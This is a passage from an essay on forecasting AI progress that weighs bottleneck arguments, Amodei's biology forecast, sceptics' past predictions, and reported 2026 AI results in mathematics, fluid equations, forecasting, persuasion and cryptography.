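One expert might be nearly sure that AI will reach this point between 2045 and 2055, while another thinks any year from 2030 to 2090 is plausible. Both could give 2050 as their best guess, but only the second has much reason to prepare for 2030. A forecast is therefore more useful with a range, such as the years between which the forecaster is 80 per cent confident that the event will fall. The wording of the question matters too. If people answering the survey are told to assume that it will happen this century, their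 answers leave out any chance that it takes longer.

People can also agree about what AI will be able to do but disagree about what will follow. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and call the technology transformative. But they think the speed at which people and organisations change will determine how soon it has large effects. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks where a computer can check the answer and its performance on open-ended tasks.

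The bottleneck formula shows how much such disagreements matter. Suppose a pessimist and an optimist agree that AI will think 100 times faster than people. The pessimist says that thinking is half the work (p = 0.5) and that the rest will take as long as ever (k = 1). The optimist says that thinking is 90 per cent of the work (p = 0.9) and that AI will make the rest five times faster (k = 5). The pessimist gets a speed-up of about 2 and the optimist one of about 34. If AI instead thinks 1,000 times faster, the speed-ups are about 2 and 48. Making the AI ten times faster barely changes the pessimist's result, so the two would learn more by studying how laboratories spend their time than by arguing about how intelligent AI will be.

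The difficulty of the task is just as uncertain. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* points out that a nuclear weapon is much harder to develop than an axe, whoever is doing it. We can't predict when a technology will arrive from the number of brilliant minds that will work on it unless we also know roughly how much work it needs.

### A century of biology in ten years?

Amodei's best-known forecast is specific enough to check. He predicts that powerful AI will speed up progress in biology about tenfold, achieving in 5 to 10 years what human biologists would have achieved in 50 to 100. He expects this progress to include preventing or treating nearly all infectious disease, eliminating most cancer and doubling the human lifespan.

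He starts with millions of AI biologists that analyse data and direct laboratory robots and human technicians. His forecast therefore also depends on having enough laboratories, animals, patients and money, and he doesn't estimate the amounts required.

His main evidence is that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or money. Many of the discoveries also came later than they could have. His example is CRISPR, which is part of a bacterial defence against viruses. He says scientists had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

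A superintelligence couldn't have worked out gene editing in 1987 from the odd repeating pattern that researchers found in bacterial DNA that year. The researchers didn't know what the pattern was for. In 2005 others noticed that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, which they could do only because databases by then contained enough viral DNA. Experiments confirmed in 2007 that the pattern was part of a defence against viruses, and gene editing followed in 2012. A superintelligence might have saved most of those last five years, and perhaps some of the earlier ones by asking for the right DNA sooner.

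In medicine, the slowest step is testing treatments in people. One round of designing a treatment, testing it and learning from the result now takes about ten years, so 50 to 100 years of ordinary progress contain 5 to 10 rounds. Fitting that many rounds into 5 to 10 years would require each to take about a year. Amodei accepts this and thinks a year is realistic for drugs that work very well.

He has a good argument for that. Many trials are long and large because the drug barely works. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to

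1 / (size of the effect)²,

so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many. In Pfizer's trial of its Covid vaccine, 162 people who got a placebo fell ill, compared with 8 who got the vaccine, and the researchers had this result within four months. But Covid was spreading fast and usually made people ill within days. Someone testing a drug against Alzheimer's disease may have to wait years for the untreated patients to get worse, however good the drug is.

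AI could also make each round more productive. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. If AI chose drugs so well that half of them succeeded, each round would yield about five times as many treatments. The table shows how much ordinary progress would then fit into 5 to 10 years, on the simple assumption that progress is proportional to the number of successful treatments:

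| Length of a round | Same success rate as now | Twice as high | Five times as high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 50–100 years | 100–200 years | 250–500 years |
| 3 years | 17–33 years | 33–67 years | 83–167 years |
| 5 years | 10–20 years | 20–40 years | 50–100 years |

Amodei's forecast is right if rounds take one year and succeed as often as now, or if they take five years and succeed five times as often. Cutting rounds to three years and doubling the success rate would both be large improvements, and together would give 33 to 67 years of progress, which overlaps with the lower part of his range. A forecast of about 20 to 70 years therefore seems reasonable for medicine as a whole, though each input is a guess. Laboratory biology could go faster, because many cell experiments take only days or weeks.

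There is also evidence for a lower figure. Jack Scannell and colleagues found in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. Over the same period, computing and DNA sequencing became far cheaper. Drugs became more expensive to develop even though scientists had become much better at some parts of the work, as we would expect from Jones's model if the bottleneck was in other parts.

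Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress happening in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year. These views are consistent because millions of AI biologists could pursue a huge number of projects at once, but no project could finish before its longest chain of experiments did.

Doubling the human lifespan is the least certain part of the forecast, because a trial that waited to see whether people lived to 150 would take decades. Amodei suggests that researchers instead find a measurement, perhaps in the blood, that shows how fast someone is ageing. They could look for one in old blood samples from people who have since died. They would also have to show that using a drug to improve the measurement makes people live longer, because a drug might improve it without slowing ageing.

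Results from human drug trials would change the estimate. If the first large group of AI-designed drugs completes trials in three years and half succeed, Amodei's range will look cautious. If they take eight years and nine out of ten fail, as drugs do now, 5 to 10 years would bring only about 6 to 13 years' worth of ordinary progress. A reliable measure of ageing would matter more for his lifespan forecast than any further increase in AI intelligence.

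## How well have past limits and past promises held up?

Nobody will be able to check Amodei's forecast for biology for years, but people have been predicting what machines will and won't do since the 1950s, and many of those predictions can now be checked. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two pioneers of AI, wrote that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Chess took 39 years, until Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. Soon after that match, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat humans at Go. It took 19. These predictions were wrong in opposite directions, which we can tell because each named a task and a date.

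### General arguments against superintelligence

Most sceptical arguments are harder to check. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) gives six reasons why AI might never improve itself at a runaway, exponential rate. He still expected AI to surpass humans in 30 or 40 years, between 2046 and 2056, so nothing that AI achieved in 2026 refutes him.

One of his reasons is that improvements may shrink. If the first adds half of the system's original ability, and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total is

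1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2,

so the system never gets beyond double its original ability. But if each improvement is nine-tenths the size of the last, the total is 1 + 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 6, and if they don't shrink at all there is no limit. Walsh gives no measurement that would tell us which case we are in. He did write that deep learning algorithms "have not improved themselves" and that people had worked out every improvement. That was a fair description of 2016. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were completing nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that its staff gave them.

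In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay in The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly says that "AIs are not getting twice as smart every 3 years". Nobody can check this because, as Kelly points out, there is no agreed scale of smartness. His claim that a general-purpose mind can't outperform specialised ones is more specific. François Chollet wrote in the same year that AI was "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks", such as playing Go. That was true in 2017, but a single model now writes software, solves research problems in mathematics and designs proteins.

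MIRI used coin tosses to show why being general can cost very little. Suppose a coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time. No rule can beat one that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance. A more general rule, which Laplace made famous, gives heads a probability of

(heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2).

After 146 heads in 200 tosses, the general rule estimates the chance of heads at 147/202, or 72.8 per cent, which is almost as good as the specialised rule's 73 per cent. If the coin is then replaced by one that lands heads 7 per cent of the time and the count restarts, the general rule's estimate soon approaches 7 per cent, while the specialised rule's stays at 73. A general mind could likewise come very close to the specialists, even if Kelly is right that no mind can be the best at everything.

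Kelly's criticism of "thinkism", his name for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress, has aged better. AI has not cured cancer or built a fusion reactor, and he argued that it could do neither just by reading the existing research, because it would need the results of experiments that nobody has done.

### The mathematics of 2026

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a unit square, for example, give four such pairs. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

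The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is older and much more famous. It specifies where a certain function equals zero, which tightly limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had produced with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a proof-checking language. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

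The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked the proof within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two programs confirmed that the code proves exactly the version of the hypothesis in Lean's standard mathematical library, which experts had already vetted. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof.

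The hypothesis is true, but people don't yet understand why. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, expects that understanding to take some time. The AI also had months of expert guidance from Alpöge on the proof. Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine*, whose report Torres summarises, contrasted this with the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

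Walsh, Kelly and Chollet never said that AI couldn't prove such things, so such proofs don't refute their general arguments. Mathematicians' specific estimates have held up less well. In 2024 Terence Tao looked at some problems from FrontierMath, a test that Epoch AI was preparing, and said they would "resist AIs for several years at least". In July 2025 Epoch AI added a harder tier, on which the best model scored about 5 per cent. In September 2026, less than two years after Tao's estimate, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version and solved the last remaining problem that no AI had solved.

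### What did AI prove about the Navier–Stokes equations?

These equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid such as water:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u − νΔu + ∇p = f, with ∇ · u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and f any outside force. The second equation makes the fluid incompressible. Since 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million to anyone who settles whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. A proof of any one of four statements would settle it. Under statements A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth. Under C and D, which allow an outside force, a flow can break down.

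OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves C, and D follows from it. For every positive viscosity, some smooth force acting on a limited region of still fluid makes the fluid's top speed grow without limit while its total energy stays finite.

Any flow obeys the equations if you define the force as whatever is left over on the left-hand side. The hard part is to find a flow that blows up while this leftover stays smooth. OpenAI's flow is a vortex that becomes thinner and spins faster. If τ is the time remaining, its radius shrinks like τ^(1/2), its height shrinks like τ^(1/2 − h) and its speed grows like τ^(−1/2 − h), where h is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. The energy of the core is proportional to its volume times the square of its speed:

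τ^(3/2 − h) × τ^(−1 − 2h) = τ^(1/2 − 3h).

When the remaining time falls by a factor of a million, the speed rises about a thousandfold, but the core's energy falls by a factor of several hundred. The leftover would become infinite where the vortex meets the calmer fluid around it. OpenAI added rapid pulses there, and the momentum they carry cancels the infinite part.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the effort began. Another model then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean and check it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called it by far the most important proof AI had found, if it held up.

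But most experts had wanted to know what happens without a force. The mathematician Luis Silvestre told Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, that the prize problem was settled but "the most important problem is unsolved". Howlett also reported a proof by three mathematicians that OpenAI's method could never work without a contrived force. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, took a different route to the unforced version in November. By then AI had helped to produce a blowup in all four cases (the Euler equations describe a fluid with no viscosity):

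| Equations | Outside force? | Who announced a blowup in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Euler | Yes | Alpöge and Buckmaster, September |
| Euler | No | OpenAI, September |
| Navier–Stokes | Yes | OpenAI, September |
| Navier–Stokes | No | Alpöge and Buckmaster, November |

The last proof starts from a computer-calculated approximate solution and shows that an exact one lies close to it. The Lean code assumes the approximate solution exists. Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, reported on 21 November that the two mathematicians had not yet released the file containing the approximate solution. Lean had therefore checked only that a blowup follows if the file is what they say it is.

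In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Hansen (2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof of the forced version doesn't match its written proof. If so, the Lean check gives no reason to trust the written proof. The Lean proof could still establish the theorem on its own, if it is valid and states the theorem correctly. Hansen also proves that no computer could translate every mathematical text faithfully, but people can still compare a particular statement with its translation.

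### Forecasting and persuasion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a bolder and more testable claim in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interest. They reasoned that people already perform close to the limit of what is possible on such tasks.

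ForecastBench, an ongoing contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests the claim about forecasting. It takes questions from prediction markets and from data on subjects such as armed conflict and share prices, so only some are geopolitical. In October 2025 the institute gave superforecasters a score of 0.081 and the best language model, GPT-4.5, a score of 0.101. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. The superforecasters' score is equivalent to giving the right answer a 72 per cent chance every time, and the model's to giving it 68 per cent.

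The best models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. Extrapolating that trend, the institute projected that they would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95 per cent range from December 2025 to January 2028. A match wouldn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who said only that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better. If people are near the limit of forecasting accuracy, the models' scores should level off soon after they pass the superforecasters' 0.081, so the prediction was wrong if the scores keep falling at the same rate for several years.

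Contests between people and programs had similar results in 2025. That spring, a team of professional forecasters clearly beat a team of the best bots in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. In the site's summer cup, an AI from the British start-up Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants, beating nearly all the people but not the best of them.

The prediction about persuasion already looks weaker. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid people for correct quiz answers. A chat partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding, tried to influence their answers. When the partner argued for a wrong answer, people chose it 46 per cent of the time with Claude and 35 per cent with a human. Wrong answers cost them money, so Claude was better than people at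 persuading them against their interest. But the human persuaders weren't trained, and the sums were small.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues did compare AI with trained people. They showed 4,955 Americans messages about political issues written by GPT-4 or by experts in persuasion, and GPT-4 rivalled the experts and beat them on some issues. However, people usually lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy. A proper test of the prediction would have AI and, say, experienced salespeople try to persuade customers to accept an offer that would leave them worse off. The models in both experiments are also far behind today's.

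### Promises that came due

Walsh quotes Vernor Vinge's 1993 prediction that within thirty years people would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence". They didn't have them by 2023. Vinge also said in the same essay that he would be surprised if such an intelligence were created after 2030, and he could still be right about the later date.

Molecular nanotechnology has a worse record. In 1995 *Wired* asked five researchers when someone would build a molecular assembler, a machine that makes things atom by atom. Their answers ranged from 2000 to 2025, with Drexler's at 2015, but all those dates have passed and no one has built an assembler.

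In 2023 titotal, the physicist who criticised the webcam claim, looked into "diamondoid bacteria". These are tiny self-copying machines made of diamond-like carbon, which Yudkowsky had suggested a superintelligence might use to kill everyone. titotal found simulations of the chemistry but no experiment in which anyone had built a diamond structure atom by atom, and little sign that people were still trying. This is stronger evidence against predictions that human engineers would succeed soon than against Yudkowsky's claim, which was about a superintelligence and had no date. Few people ever worked on the problem, so their failure is only weak evidence that it is impossible.

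Drexler had suggested in 1981 that engineers could start towards molecular machines by designing proteins, and that part of his programme has gone much better. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins, with specialised biology models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. In laboratory tests, about 11 per cent of the designs bound to their targets. That sounds low, but a laboratory can test many designs at once. If each has an independent 11 per cent chance, the probability that at least one of 20 works is

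1 − 0.89²⁰ ≈ 0.90.

Binding to a target is only an early step towards a drug, and a much smaller one towards a machine that builds other machines.

The Remote Labor Index provides another check on the enthusiasts' claims by testing AI on messy, real freelance projects, such as making a video or drawing up plans for a building. People judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, the month that AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, the best public model still failed at most of the projects. Anthropic reported that month that Claude Fable 5.2 had succeeded on 41.3 per cent, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were at about 21 per cent.

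This is weak support for the sceptics, because the best score doubled about four times in 13 months. That growth is hard to reconcile with Kelly's view that AI's output wasn't growing exponentially, although this is only one benchmark and doesn't measure smartness. The score is a percentage and can't keep doubling, so the index can't show how long such growth will last.

### One code broken, two standing

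Cryptography doesn't clearly support either side. HAWK was a candidate for a new American standard for digital signatures that even quantum computers couldn't forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that halved HAWK's effective key strength. A key that once took 2¹²⁸ steps to break, for example, would now take about 2⁶⁴, which is 18 billion billion times fewer. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

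HAWK relied on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. So do ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which signs messages. Both are already American standards. In November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in far less than exponential time. A panel of cryptographers found that it doesn't break either standard, although they expect the attack to improve. NIST, the agency responsible for the standards, said it remained confident in them. Anthropic's model had also found proofs that support the security of some other lattice systems.

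A prediction in June 2026 that AI couldn't break a code that experts had failed to break would have been wrong within weeks, but it would also have been wrong, so far, to conclude from this that AI would soon break every code. As with the exponential time hypothesis, which AI refuted in October, the experts' failure to find an attack was weaker evidence of security than it seemed. Their failure to break the two standards that have survived is also weaker evidence than it seems.

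### Is there a pattern?

Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, argues that AI does best where feedback is fast and answers are clearly right or wrong, as in mathematics, coding and weather forecasting. He says curing cancer is different because experiments on living things can take years. He adds that the physicists at Los Alamos accounted for only 4 per cent of the cost of the first atomic bombs, while the plants that made uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 per cent. By the bottleneck formula, faster thinking alone would have helped little with those plants.

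One reason for such a pattern may be that answers are easier to check in some fields than in others. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 mathematics problems and in October 2026 released solutions or progress on 372 of them, or about 9 per cent, which is close to the 11 per cent for its proteins. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, one success takes 1/q attempts on average, so about 11 in mathematics and 9 in protein design. A computer can check 11 proofs for very little money, but nine protein tests need a laboratory, and nine human drug trials could take decades. AI can also practise on problems that a computer can grade, which is harder to arrange when the answer comes years later.

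Mukunda expects intelligence to be worth less and less as AI uses up the problems with quick feedback. Yet progress on the Remote Labor Index was very fast even though people have to judge the work, and models matched or beat people at persuasion early on. These two cases suggest that he may have defined too narrowly the problems where AI can progress quickly, though neither involves waiting years for an experiment.

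Choosing examples after the fact can create a pattern where none exists. Walsh quotes Steven Pinker's list of futuristic ideas that never arrived, such as domed cities and jet-pack commuting. Someone else could list video calls and pocket computers, which did arrive. People still repeat Hut's remark about Go because it turned out to be so wrong. OpenAI first set its agents to work on every open Millennium problem, then moved them to Navier–Stokes when it looked most promising, and we heard about that one. Benchmarks are a biased sample too, because researchers design new ones that current AI fails, which leaves scores plenty of room to rise.

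A better test uses a list of predictions made before anyone knew the answers. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach each of 32 milestones. The typical estimate for proving theorems good enough for top mathematics journals was about 2060, which was more than thirty years too late. For folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant, it was about 2022, but no robot could do that in 2022. The researchers were about right on poker. These three results fit the idea that AI moves fastest where a computer can check the answer, but Grace and colleagues chose the milestones, and three are too few to establish it.
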